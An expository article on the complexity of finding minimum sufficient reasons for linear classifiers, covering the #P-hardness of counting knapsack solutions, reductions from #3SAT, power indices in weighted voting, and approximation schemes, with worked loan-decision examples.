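# The computational hardness of finding minimal sufficient reasons for linear classifiers, and its proof by counting knapsack solutions

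## Linear classifiers, sufficient reasons and counting problems

A linear classifier, one of the simplest models in machine learning, multiplies each feature of an input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) treats it as folklore that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks, and tests that belief mathematically.

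A linear classifier's weights alone do not explain an individual decision. An applicant turned down by a bank wants a short list of the facts in the application that settled the decision. Formal explainable AI, which seeks explanations with mathematical guarantees, calls such lists sufficient reasons. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes them as answering the question "what is enough to justify this prediction?" Complexity theory, the study of how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input, provides a way to measure how hard it is to find the shortest list. For linear classifiers, this difficulty depends on whether the list must settle the decision with certainty or only with high probability.

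### A loan decision with four features

Let every feature take the value 0 or 1. A linear classifier with d features consists of weights w = (w1, …, wd) and a threshold t, all rational and possibly negative. It outputs 1 on an input x if the weighted sum w·x = w1x1 + … + wdxd is at least t, and 0 otherwise. Some authors call it a "linear model" or "perceptron". Barceló and colleagues use a bias b instead of a threshold and output 1 when w·x + b ≥ 0, which is equivalent when t = −b.

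Suppose a bank approves a loan when the weighted sum reaches 6, and two people apply.

| Feature | Weight | Marta | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Owns a home | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Has savings | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Existing customer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 12 | 5 |

Marta gets the loan and Tom does not.

A partial instance is an input with some features left undefined, marked ⊥. For example, (1, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥) records only a steady income. The size of a partial instance is the number of defined features, so this one has size 1. A completion fills in every undefined feature with a 0 or a 1, so this partial instance has 2³ = 8 completions. A partial instance is a sufficient reason for an input x if it agrees with x on every defined feature and the classifier gives all its completions the same output as x.

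Marta's steady income is a sufficient reason for her approval because it is worth 6 points by itself. Tom's lack of a steady income is not a sufficient reason for his rejection, because a homeowner with savings and an existing account would reach 6 points without it. But (0, ⊥, ⊥, 0) is a sufficient reason, because an applicant with neither a steady income nor an existing account can get at most 5 points from home and savings.

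Checking a sufficient reason requires testing only one completion. For an approval, this is the least favourable one, which sets each undefined feature to 0 if its weight is positive and to 1 if its weight is negative. If this completion still reaches the threshold, all the others do too. For a rejection, the same check works with the most favourable completion.

Marta has other sufficient reasons. One is (⊥, 1, 1, 1), because home, savings and account add up to exactly 6. If any of the three becomes undefined, some completion falls short, so no proper subset of these features is still a reason. Such a reason is called subset-minimal. A reason is minimum if no other reason has fewer features, and this one is not minimum because the steady income alone is a sufficient reason. Every minimum reason is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal reason may not be minimum, so a search that stops at the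 first reason it cannot shrink may return three features when one is enough.

Papers differ on whether a sufficient reason must be minimal. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, adopted the name "sufficient reason" for what earlier work had called a PI-explanation, after the prime implicants of logic, and they included subset-minimality in the definition. Other papers call the same notion an "abductive explanation". In Darwiche and Hirth's example, a college admits Greg, who passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience. The exam and the earlier application together form one sufficient reason, and the exam and the work experience form another, so even a shortest reason need not be unique. Barceló and colleagues leave minimality out of the definition and state it separately, which is more convenient for studying the size of reasons.

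The size of a sufficient reason matters because people have to read it. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, suggest that more than nine features are probably too many, citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of human information processing.

### Existence, counts and thresholds

Setting the applicants aside, we can ask whether some subset of the four weights 6, 3, 2 and 1 adds up to exactly 6. This is an instance of the subset sum problem. The answer is yes, since the 6 alone will do, and anyone can check a proposed subset by adding up its numbers.

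Complexity theorists sort yes/no questions by how much time they take to answer. The class P contains those that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short witness that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For subset sum, the witness is the subset. Searching for it by trying every subset can take exponentially many steps, because n numbers have 2ⁿ subsets. Subset sum is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist.

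Two subsets add up to 6, the 6 alone and 3 + 2 + 1. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of the functions that count the witnesses of an NP problem in this way. FP, the counterpart of P for questions whose answer is a number, consists of the functions that can be computed in polynomial time. *Counting Value Sets* (2011) describes the yes/no version of subset sum as NP-complete and the counting version, #SubsetSum, as #P-complete, which makes #SubsetSum one of the hardest problems in #P.

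#Knapsack is the closely related problem of counting the subsets of given whole numbers s1, …, sn whose sum is at most a capacity T. With the four weights 6, 3, 2 and 1 and a capacity of 5, the count is 7 out of 16 subsets, because the 6 does not fit and, of the eight subsets of 3, 2 and 1, only the full one is too heavy. Deciding whether a solution exists is trivial, since the empty set always fits, but counting the solutions is hard. Arora and Barak (2007) give another example of this gap in *Computational Complexity*. An algorithm can tell in linear time whether a directed graph contains a cycle, but if one could count the simple cycles in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

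The equation FP = #P means that every counting problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has ruled this out, though most results about counting assume that it is false. It would imply P = NP, since counting the solutions also shows whether there are any. Mark Jerrum points out in the lecture chapter *#P-completeness* that the reverse implication is not known to hold, so FP ≠ #P might be true even if P = NP.

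A third kind of question, between existence and counting, is whether at least m subsets fit, meaning that each has a sum of at most T. The answer is yes or no, but a "yes" has no obvious short witness, because a list of m subsets may be exponentially long. Such questions belong to the class PP. The textbook definition of PP sets the bound at half of all candidate witnesses, and Haase and Kiefer (2015), in *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems*, show why other bounds are no different. Suppose the question is whether at least 4 of the 16 subsets fit. An algorithm that picks a subset at random and accepts if it fits would accept with probability at least 1/4 exactly when the answer is yes. If the algorithm first tosses a biased coin and accepts outright with probability 1/3, this threshold rises to 1/3 + (2/3)(1/4) = 1/2, as the definition requires. For bounds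 above one half, the algorithm uses a coin that rejects outright instead.

### Reductions

A reduction from problem A to problem B is an algorithm that solves A using a solver for B. If the algorithm itself runs in polynomial time, B is at least as hard as A, up to a polynomial factor.

The strictest kind of reduction that matters for counting is the parsimonious reduction, which translates each input of A into a single input of B with exactly the same number of solutions. For example, we can use one to count how many of the 16 possible applicant profiles would get the bank's loan. Switching every 0 in a profile to 1 and every 1 to 0 turns a profile worth s points into one worth 12 − s. Profiles with at least 6 points therefore correspond one-to-one to profiles with at most 6, so a #Knapsack solver run on the weights with capacity 6 returns the answer, which is 9.

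A parsimonious reduction also proves the #P-completeness of #SAT, the problem of counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, which is the first #P-complete problem in most textbooks. Arora and Barak observe that the classical proof that satisfiability is NP-complete matches witnesses with satisfying assignments one to one. The reduction therefore preserves the number of witnesses, so the counting version needs no separate proof.

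A Turing reduction is less restrictive, because it may call the solver for B many times, on different inputs, and compute with the answers. For example, two calls to a #Knapsack solver are enough to count the subsets of 6, 3, 2 and 1 that add up to exactly 6. Nine subsets have a sum of at most 6 and seven have a sum of at most 5, so two add up to exactly 6. Barceló and colleagues use this subtraction to show that #Knapsack is at least as hard as #SubsetSum.

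A problem is conventionally called #P-hard if every function in #P has a polynomial-time Turing reduction to it, and #P-complete if it also belongs to #P. *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (2023) notes that Turing reductions are the typical choice for counting problems. The main reason, according to Jerrum's chapter, is that many hardness proofs recover a count by evaluating a polynomial at several points, and each evaluation requires one call to the solver.

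A yes/no problem can be #P-hard only in this liberal sense. A parsimonious reduction would have to obtain a count such as 7 from a single answer, which can only be 0 or 1. Lecture notes from the University of Washington reject ordinary one-call reductions between counting functions for the same reason. Several calls together can determine the count. For example, the number of subsets that fit a capacity of 5 is between 1 and 16. Asking whether it is at least 9 (no), 5 (yes), 7 (yes) and 8 (no) shows that it is 7. Each question halves the range, so n questions are enough for n numbers, even though the count may be as large as 2ⁿ. This is why, as Arora and Barak state, PP = P holds exactly when #P = FP.

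The distinction matters for explanations because complexity theorists usually replace "find the smallest sufficient reason" with the yes/no question of whether a reason with at most k features exists. Answering this question for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the smallest size, and if the question is hard, finding the smallest reason is hard too. Asking for the size directly would not help a parsimonious reduction much either, because the size is a number between 0 and d, which is far too small to encode a count that may be as large as 2ᵈ. Any proof that small explanations are #P-hard to find therefore has to combine the answers to questions about many explanations to get the count.

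### Binary and unary weights

Running time is measured against the length of the input, which depends on how one writes the numbers. A weight of a quintillion (10¹⁸) takes 60 digits in binary, but a quintillion strokes in unary, which uses one stroke for each unit. An algorithm that needs a quintillion steps is therefore fast relative to the length of the unary input but extremely slow relative to the length of the binary input.

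Such an algorithm exists for #Knapsack. It keeps a table that records how many subsets reach each sum from 0 to T, and it processes the numbers one at a time. For each number s, it adds the old entry for r − s to the entry for each sum r. With a capacity of 5, the table starts as 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, since only the empty set is available. After the numbers 1, 2 and 3, it is 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1. The 6 exceeds the capacity and changes nothing, so the entries add up to 7, as before. The procedure takes about n × T additions, which is polynomial in T but exponential in the number of T's digits. This is called pseudo-polynomial time.

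Barceló and colleagues define #Knapsack with numbers written in binary, and its #P-completeness depends on that encoding. Likewise, for a linear classifier, counting the completions of a partial instance that get output 1 is #P-complete when the weights are written in binary, but takes polynomial time when they are whole numbers written in unary. For neural networks with several layers, the count stays #P-complete even in unary. The hardness results for linear classifiers therefore depend on weights with many digits, and the bank's four small weights pose no difficulty.

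### The result

Counting problems arise when explanations are probabilistic. A δ-sufficient reason for x is a partial instance of x for which a uniformly random completion gets the same output as x with probability at least δ. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes this as a natural generalisation of sufficient reasons, which guarantee the output. Nine of the bank's 16 profiles get the loan, so for δ = 0.55 Marta's approval has a δ-sufficient reason with no features in it.

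Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that an algorithm can find a minimum sufficient reason for a linear classifier in polynomial time. Subercaseaux and colleagues showed in 2025 that if the reason only has to hold with probability δ, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute even the size of the smallest one for every classifier, input and δ, unless FP = #P.

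## 1979 to 2019: counting knapsack solutions is hard exactly and easy approximately

Leslie Valiant introduced the class #P in 1979, in a paper on the permanent of a matrix. The permanent adds up the same products as the determinant, but without subtracting any. For a matrix of 0s and 1s, it counts the ways to match every row with a different column so that every matched entry is 1. An algorithm can quickly find one such matching or show that none exists, but Valiant proved that counting them is #P-complete. A counting problem can therefore be as hard as any in #P even when it is easy to tell whether a solution exists, as it is for #Knapsack.

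Barceló and colleagues write that #Knapsack is well known to be #P-complete, but that they found no proper reference for this. Their short proof starts from #SubsetSum, whose hardness they take from a 2009 paper on the travelling salesman problem with pickups and deliveries. A proof can also start directly from logic and reach #Knapsack in two steps that need little more than addition.

### From formulas to sums

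The starting point is #3SAT, the problem of counting the satisfying assignments of a formula made of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins at most three literals by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. #3SAT is as hard as #SAT because an algorithm can rewrite any formula in this form. For each "and" and "or" in the original formula, it adds a new variable and short clauses that force the variable to equal the result of that operation. The original variables determine the new ones, so the number of satisfying assignments stays the same.

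The reduction to #SubsetSum turns the formula into a list of decimal numbers with one digit for each variable and one for each clause. Every variable gets two numbers, one for "true" and one for "false", and both have a 1 in the variable's column. The "true" number also has a 1 in the column of each clause that contains the variable, and the "false" number has a 1 in the column of each clause that contains its negation. Every clause gets two slack numbers, one with a 1 in the clause's column and the other with a 2, and both have zeros elsewhere. The target has a 1 in each variable column and a 4 in each clause column.

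For the formula (x1 or x2 or x3), which has a single clause, the numbers are these:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Clause | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1001 |
| x1 false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1000 |
| x2 true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| x2 false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| x3 true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| x3 false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Slack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
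| **Target** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1114 |

No column can produce a carry, because a variable column adds up to at most 2 and a clause column to at most 6 (3 from the literals and 3 from the slack numbers). A subset therefore reaches the target only if each column has the right sum. For the variable columns, this means the subset must contain exactly one of each variable's two numbers, so it describes a true/false assignment.

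In a clause's column, the true literals contribute 1, 2 or 3 if the assignment satisfies the clause. The slack numbers can supply the remaining 3, 2 or 1 in exactly one way each, using both numbers, the 2 alone or the 1 alone, respectively. If no literal in the clause is true, the slack numbers would have to supply 4, but they add up to only 3. For instance, setting only x1 to true gives 1001 + 100 + 10 = 1111, and reaching the target of 1114 takes both slack numbers. Setting all three variables to false gives 1110, which is too low to reach 1114 even with both. Seven of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so exactly seven subsets add up to 1114.

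The reduction is therefore parsimonious, but this depends on the choice of slack numbers. Two slack numbers equal to 1 and a target digit of 3 would suffice to prove subset sum NP-complete, but they would not preserve the number of solutions. A clause with two true literals would need one more unit, which either slack number could supply, so the clause's seven satisfying assignments would produce ten subsets.

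### From sums to a knapsack

The subtraction that Barceló and colleagues use needs two knapsack counts, but one is enough if we add a number to the list. Let s1, …, sn have the total S, let T be the target, and write s(A) for the sum of a subset A. Add the number b = |S − 2T| and set the capacity to the larger of T and S − T. Then

#Knapsack(s1, …, sn, b) = #SubsetSum(s1, …, sn; T) + 2ⁿ.

To see why, suppose that S ≥ 2T, so that b = S − 2T and the capacity is S − T.

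- A subset A together with b fits if s(A) + S − 2T ≤ S − T, which means s(A) ≤ T.
- A subset A without b fits if s(A) ≤ S − T, which means that the numbers left out of A add up to at least T. Every subset is the complement of exactly one other, so there are as many such A as there are subsets with a sum of at least T.

Adding the two cases counts each of the 2ⁿ subsets once, and those that sum to exactly T a second time. If S < 2T, then b = 2T − S and the capacity is T. The subsets without b now give the condition s(A) ≤ T and those with b give the other condition, so the total is the same.

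In the example, the eight numbers add up to 2226 and twice the target is 2228, so b = 2 and the capacity is 1114. The knapsack has 2⁸ + 7 = 263 solutions, and subtracting 256 recovers the seven satisfying assignments.

A polynomial-time algorithm for #Knapsack would therefore solve #3SAT, and with it every problem in #P, in polynomial time. #Knapsack is also in #P, since we can check whether a subset fits by adding up its weights, so it is #P-complete. No reduction from #3SAT to #Knapsack can preserve the count exactly, because a formula may have no satisfying assignment but the empty set always fits in a knapsack. The final subtraction is therefore unavoidable.

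### The same count in weighted voting

Game theorists encountered this counting problem decades before anyone asked about explaining classifiers. In a weighted voting game, each member has a number of votes, and a motion passes if the votes in favour reach a quota. The bank in the previous section approves loans by this rule, so suppose four shareholders have 6, 3, 2 and 1 votes and the quota is 6.

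The Banzhaf index measures a member's power as the fraction of coalitions of the other members that lose without that member and win with that member. The largest shareholder turns seven of the eight coalitions into winning ones. Each of the other three does this for only one, because a coalition without the largest shareholder needs all three of them, so these three have equal power despite holding unequal numbers of votes.

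A member with w votes turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it if the coalition has between the quota minus w and the quota minus 1 votes. The number of such coalitions is the difference between two #Knapsack counts. For a member with one vote, it is the number of coalitions exactly one vote short of the quota, which is a #SubsetSum count. Computing the index is therefore #P-hard, and even deciding whether a one-vote member has any power is as hard as subset sum.

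Prasad and Kelly studied the complexity of computing the Banzhaf index in 1990. Deng and Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that the Shapley–Shubik index is also hard to compute. This index measures how often a given member's arrival makes the group reach the quota when members join in random order. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) shows that deciding in which of two voting games a given member has more power is PP-complete for both indices, which means it is as hard as any problem in PP, the yes/no counterpart of counting.

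### The exact table

The pseudo-polynomial algorithm described earlier records how many subsets reach each exact sum. Approximation works better with cumulative counts. Let N(i, r) be the number of subsets of the first i numbers whose sum is at most r. Such a subset either leaves out the number si or includes it, so

N(i, r) = N(i − 1, r) + N(i − 1, r − si),

where N(0, r) = 1 for every r ≥ 0, and N(i, r) = 0 if r is negative. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a capacity of 8, this gives:

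| Capacity r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The five solutions are the empty set, the three single numbers and 3 + 5. The final entry is the sum of two entries in the row above. The 4 at capacity 8 counts the solutions without the 6, and the 1 at capacity 8 − 6 = 2 counts the solution that includes it.

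The table is consistent with the hardness proof because it has T + 1 columns, and T can be enormous. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses produces 500 numbers and a target with 250 digits. These are easy to write down, but the table would have more than 10²⁴⁹ columns. No known exact algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case, though the table is practical when the numbers are small. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) also achieves pseudo-polynomial time, for a kind of probabilistic explanation of naive Bayes classifiers.

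### What an approximation can and cannot do

An approximation scheme takes an error bound ε along with the numbers. If Z is the true count, it returns an estimate between (1 − ε)Z and (1 + ε)Z, in time polynomial in the length of the input and in 1/ε. A randomised scheme may miss this range with probability at most 1/3. Running it repeatedly and taking the median estimate makes this probability as small as desired. #Knapsack has both randomised and deterministic schemes.

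Exact counting remains hard despite these schemes, as the 263 solutions above illustrate. If we know this number only to within 1%, subtracting 256 tells us only that the formula has between five and nine satisfying assignments. For n numbers, distinguishing an unsatisfiable formula from one with a single satisfying assignment means distinguishing a count of 2ⁿ from 2ⁿ + 1. This requires an ε of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a running time polynomial in 1/ε becomes exponential in n.

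#SubsetSum does not have a deterministic scheme of this kind unless P = NP. An estimate with a bounded relative error is zero exactly when the true count is zero, so it would reveal whether any subset reaches the target. #Knapsack escapes this argument because its count is never zero.

### Counting by sampling

The most obvious way to estimate the count is to draw random subsets and see what fraction of them fit, which works only if that fraction is reasonably large. With 100 numbers all equal to 1 and a capacity of 10, only about 1.9 × 10¹³ of the 2¹⁰⁰ subsets fit, or about 1.5 in every 10¹⁷. A billion random samples would almost certainly contain no solution.

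A random walk can instead stay among the solutions. It starts from the empty set. At each step it picks one of the numbers at random, removing it if it is in the subset and adding it if it is not, unless that would exceed the capacity. Each move is as likely as its reverse, so in the long run the walk visits all solutions equally often. It is hard to prove how soon this happens, because the walk might spend a very long time in one region before it reaches another.

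Jin, Park and Saha (2026) trace the history in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack*. In 1993 Martin Dyer and five co-authors proved a bound of roughly 2 to the power √n steps, much better than 2ⁿ but not polynomial. In 1999 Ben Morris and Alistair Sinclair proved that a polynomial number of steps is enough, which gave the first randomised approximation scheme for #Knapsack. They did this by constructing routes between all pairs of solutions so that no single move appears in too many routes.

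Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 how to estimate the number of solutions from random solutions. Their method writes the count as the reciprocal of a product of fractions that sampling can estimate. In the last column of the table above, for example, four of the five solutions for 3, 5 and 6 leave out the 6. Of the four solutions for 3 and 5, two leave out the 5, and of the two solutions for 3 alone, one leaves out the 3. The product of these fractions is 4/5 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/5, so the count is 5.

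At least half of all solutions leave out any given number, because removing that number from a solution that includes it leaves another solution. None of these fractions can therefore be small, so a moderate number of samples estimates each one well, even if the solutions make up only 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of all subsets.

### Dyer's smaller table

Dyer returned to the problem in 2003 with a simpler method, which shrinks the numbers until the exact table is small and then uses sampling to correct the resulting error. The method replaces each number s with n²s/T, rounded down, and the capacity T with n². The table then has about n³ entries, however many digits the original numbers had. Every subset that fit before still fits, but some subsets that were slightly too heavy may now fit too, so the new count Z′ can be larger than Z.

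Rounding adds at most n false solutions for each true one. Rounding down loses less than one unit per number, and one unit equals T/n² on the original scale. A subset that fits after rounding therefore has an original sum below T + T/n. If this sum is more than T, the largest number in the subset is more than T/n, and removing it leaves a true solution. At most n false solutions can lead to the same true solution, because only n numbers could have been removed. Hence Z ≤ Z′ ≤ (n + 1)Z.

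The small table also makes it easy to draw random solutions of the rounded problem. Starting from the last number, the algorithm includes each one with a probability calculated from the table's counts. It then multiplies Z′ by the share of samples that fit the original capacity. The expected share is at least 1/(n + 1), so about n/ε² samples are enough, and drawing each one takes about n steps.

For 3, 5 and 6 with a capacity of 8, the recipe leaves the three numbers unchanged and raises the capacity to 9. Six subsets then fit, but one of them, 3 + 6, is a false solution because it exceeds 8. Five sixths of the samples should therefore pass the check, which gives a count of 6 × 5/6 = 5.

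This version takes about n³ + n²/ε² steps. Dyer reduced the n³ to about n²·⁵ by randomising the rounding. For a fixed ε, this remained the fastest scheme for more than twenty years, according to Jin and colleagues.

### Rounding the counts instead of the numbers

Dyer's method needs randomness to correct the error from rounding. A deterministic algorithm can't save space by keeping only some of the table's columns, say those for capacities that grow by 1% at a time, because a tiny change in capacity can change the count drastically. If there are twenty numbers all equal to a million, only the empty set fits in a capacity of 999,999, but there are 21 solutions with a capacity of a million.

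The remedy is to round the counts and keep the capacities exact. Stefankovic, Vempala and Vigoda (2010), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions*, did this by indexing the table by count and storing capacities in it. For each i and each count a, the entry τ(i, a) is the smallest capacity at which at least a subsets of the first i numbers fit. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, the entries for a = 1 to 6 are 0, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The number of solutions for a capacity of 8 is the largest a whose entry is at most 8, which is again 5.

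To compute an entry, suppose a fraction α of the a subsets leave out si and the rest include it. Both groups have to fit, so the required capacity is the larger of τ(i − 1, αa) and τ(i − 1, (1 − α)a) + si. The algorithm chooses the α that minimizes this capacity.

An exact table of this kind would have up to 2ⁿ columns. The algorithm keeps only the columns for a = 1, Q, Q², Q³ and so on, where Q = 1 + ε/(n + 1), and about n²/ε of them are enough to reach 2ⁿ. Rounding down to the nearest column adds an error of at most a factor of Q in each of the n rows, and reading off the answer adds one more such factor. The estimate is therefore never too low, and it is too high by a factor of at most Qⁿ⁺¹ ≤ e^ε, which is about 1 + ε when ε is small. The algorithm takes about n³/ε steps, up to a logarithmic factor.

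Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka independently found a deterministic scheme by a different method. The two groups published together as Gopalan, Klivans and colleagues (2011), in *An FPTAS for #Knapsack and Related Counting Problems*. FPTAS stands for "fully polynomial-time approximation scheme", the usual name for a deterministic scheme of this type. The method of Gopalan, Klivans and Meka uses branching programs, which are layered diagrams that process the numbers one at a time and track the running sum. It also works for a fixed number of capacity constraints at once, a case to which the turned-around table does not extend.

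Rizzi and Tomescu (2013), in *Combinatorial decomposition approaches for efficient counting and random generation FPTASes*, rounded the counts more directly. They keep the ordinary recurrence for N(i, r) but store each count as a floating-point number, with an exact exponent and only the first 1 + log₂(n/ε) binary digits. For 100 numbers and an error of 1%, about 15 digits are enough. They published the knapsack result in a journal in 2019.

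Cutting off the remaining digits lowers a count by at most a fraction ε/n. The recurrence only adds counts, and adding two estimates that are each at most 3% too low gives a sum that is at most 3% too low. The relative error therefore grows only through rounding. After n rows, the estimate is at least (1 − ε/n)ⁿ times the true count, and therefore at least 1 − ε times the true count. Subtraction can make the relative error grow, as the example of 263 − 256 showed.

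Rounding also makes the table small. The count in each row never falls as the capacity grows, so the algorithm only has to store the capacities where the rounded count changes. There are at most 2n²/ε different floating-point numbers of this length, so for a knapsack problem with 100 numbers and a 1% error, each row has at most two million changes, even if the capacity has a thousand digits. Barceló and colleagues later applied these deterministic schemes to count the completions of a linear classifier to within a factor of 1 ± ε.

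### Faster schemes since 2018

Gawrychowski, Markin and Weimann (2018), in *A Faster FPTAS for #Knapsack*, were the first to stop processing the numbers one at a time. Their algorithm splits a large set of numbers in half, computes a rounded table for each half and combines the two tables. Every subset with sum r consists of a subset of one half with some sum r′ and a subset of the other half with sum r − r′, so the algorithm multiplies the corresponding counts and adds up the products. This reduces the running time from about n³/ε to about n²·⁵/ε¹·⁵.

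Jin and colleagues speed up the combining step. Their algorithm sorts the numbers by size, then puts those in odd positions in one half and those in even positions in the other. Neighbouring numbers are similar, so the two halves contribute similar sums in nearly all solutions. The algorithm can then skip combinations whose two sums differ too much, provided that these account for at most a fraction ε of the solutions. Earlier algorithms got this balance by splitting the numbers at random, whereas the odd–even split is deterministic. The running time falls to about n²·⁴/ε¹·⁴, the best so far without randomness.

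Randomised schemes have improved much more. Feng and Jin (2024) refined Dyer's method in *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Subquadratic Time*, cutting the running time to about n¹·⁵/ε². Subquadratic times are rare in approximate counting because multiplying many estimated fractions requires many samples to keep the product's error small. Jin, Park and Saha then reduced the running time to about n/ε² in a 2026 manuscript.

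This last improvement relies on a technique that also overcomes the rarity of solutions. The technique includes each number s in a random subset with probability 1/(1 + e^(λs)) instead of 1/2, where a larger λ favours lighter subsets. With 100 numbers all equal to 1 and a capacity of 10, choosing λ so that each probability is 1/10 makes a random subset fit 58% of the time, instead of 1.5 times in 10¹⁷.

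The samples are no longer uniform, but the bias has a simple form. A subset A now has probability e^(−λs(A))/P, where P is the product of the factors 1 + e^(−λsi). If we give each subset that fits the value e^(λ(s(A) − T)) and every other subset the value 0, the dependence on s(A) cancels, and each solution contributes the same amount to the average value r. Therefore

Z = e^(λT) · P · r,

and only r remains to be estimated. If λ is such that between 40% and 60% of the samples fit, r is at least 1/(5n), however rare the solutions are among all subsets.

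Estimating r by sampling still takes about 1/ε² samples. In *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Almost Linear Time* (manuscript dated 2 December 2026), Chen, Ma and colleagues instead compute the necessary probabilities with Fourier analysis. Their algorithm takes time proportional to n + 1/ε¹⁺ᶜ for any fixed c > 0. Unless ε is very small, this is proportional to the time needed to read the numbers. They designed the proof's overall approach and credit the AI model GPT Astra Ultra with the technical details.

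The main schemes compare as follows, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Here c is again any fixed positive constant.

| Scheme | Type | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and Sinclair, 1999 | Randomised | n⁴·⁵⁺ᶜ + n²/ε² |
| Dyer, 2003 | Randomised | n²·⁵ + n²/ε² |
| Gopalan and colleagues, 2011 | Deterministic | n³/ε |
| Gawrychowski and colleagues, 2018 | Deterministic | n²·⁵/ε¹·⁵ |
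| Feng and Jin, 2024 | Randomised | n¹·⁵/ε² |
| Jin and colleagues, 2026 | Deterministic | n²·⁴/ε¹·⁴ |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Randomised | n + 1/ε¹⁺ᶜ |

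## 2020 to 2023: from explanations that always hold to explanations that usually hold

Two papers from 2020 show that a linear classifier's decisions are easy to explain when the explanation must always hold. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that lists all the subset-minimal reasons for a decision without long waits between them. Barceló and colleagues compare linear classifiers with decision trees and neural networks on four kinds of question. Both groups find a minimum sufficient reason by including the most important features first.

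### Taking the highest scores first

The method gives every feature a score equal to the size of its weight, positive if the feature's value in the input supports the output and negative if it opposes it. Suppose the bank now uses six features and approves a loan when the weighted sum reaches 3. A new applicant, Ana, gets 9 points.

| Feature | Weight | Ana | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 6 | 1 | 6 |
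| Missed a payment | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Owns a home | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Existing customer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has other loans | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Has savings | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Ana has 6 points to spare. Leaving a feature with a positive score undefined loses that many points in the least favourable completion. A feature with a negative score already has its least favourable value, so leaving it undefined loses no points. A partial instance is therefore a sufficient reason for the approval exactly when the positive scores of its undefined features add up to at most 6. For a rejection, they would have to add up to less than the applicant's distance from the threshold, because an applicant who exactly reaches the threshold is approved.

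Ana's positive scores total 16, and the defined features must account for at least 10 of that. The algorithm works down the table. Steady income gives 6, and adding the clean payment record brings the total to 11, so these two features are a sufficient reason. The least favourable completion, an applicant with other loans and no home, savings or existing account, still gets 4 points. No single feature is enough, because no score reaches 10.

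An exchange argument proves that the method always finds a minimum reason. If a minimum reason with k features lacks one of the k highest-scoring features, it must contain a feature from outside the top k. Swapping the two can't lower the total score, so the result is still a sufficient reason with k features. After at most k such swaps, the reason consists of the top k features, which are the ones the method picks.

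Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that this is a knapsack problem, in which one has to reach a required total value with the least total weight. The general problem is NP-hard, but here every feature has the same weight because only the number of features matters, so sorting them by score solves it. If some facts took longer to explain than others and the bank wanted the reason with the shortest total explanation, the problem would be NP-hard.

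The method also covers naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply probabilities instead of adding points. In an example from Marques-Silva and colleagues, such a classifier guesses whether a radio listener is young or old from whether they like each of four stations. Only one listener in ten is young, so the odds of "young" start at 1 to 9. Each answer multiplies the odds by its probability among young listeners divided by its probability among old ones. Liking the first station multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.03, or about 32, disliking the second by 19, liking the third by 1/17 and disliking the fourth by 3.2. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which makes the classifier linear.

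The final odds are about 12.6 to 1 for "young". The greedy method fixes the answers for the first two stations and then stops. Even with the least favourable answers for the other two, "young" remains slightly more likely, at odds of 1.05 to 1. Earlier exact algorithms for naive Bayes classifiers needed exponential time and memory in the worst case, whereas the greedy method needs little more time than sorting the features.

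### Listing all subset-minimal reasons

One decision can have many subset-minimal reasons. If 20 features each have a score of 1 and a reason needs a total score of 10, any ten of the features form a subset-minimal reason, so there are 184,756 such reasons. No algorithm can list exponentially many reasons in polynomial time, so a more suitable goal is polynomial delay, meaning that the algorithm takes polynomial time to find each new reason.

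Marques-Silva and colleagues achieve this with a search that goes through the features from the highest score to the lowest. For each feature, the search tries first defining it and then leaving it undefined. It reports a reason as soon as the scores of the defined features reach the required total, and abandons a branch when the remaining scores are too small to reach that total.

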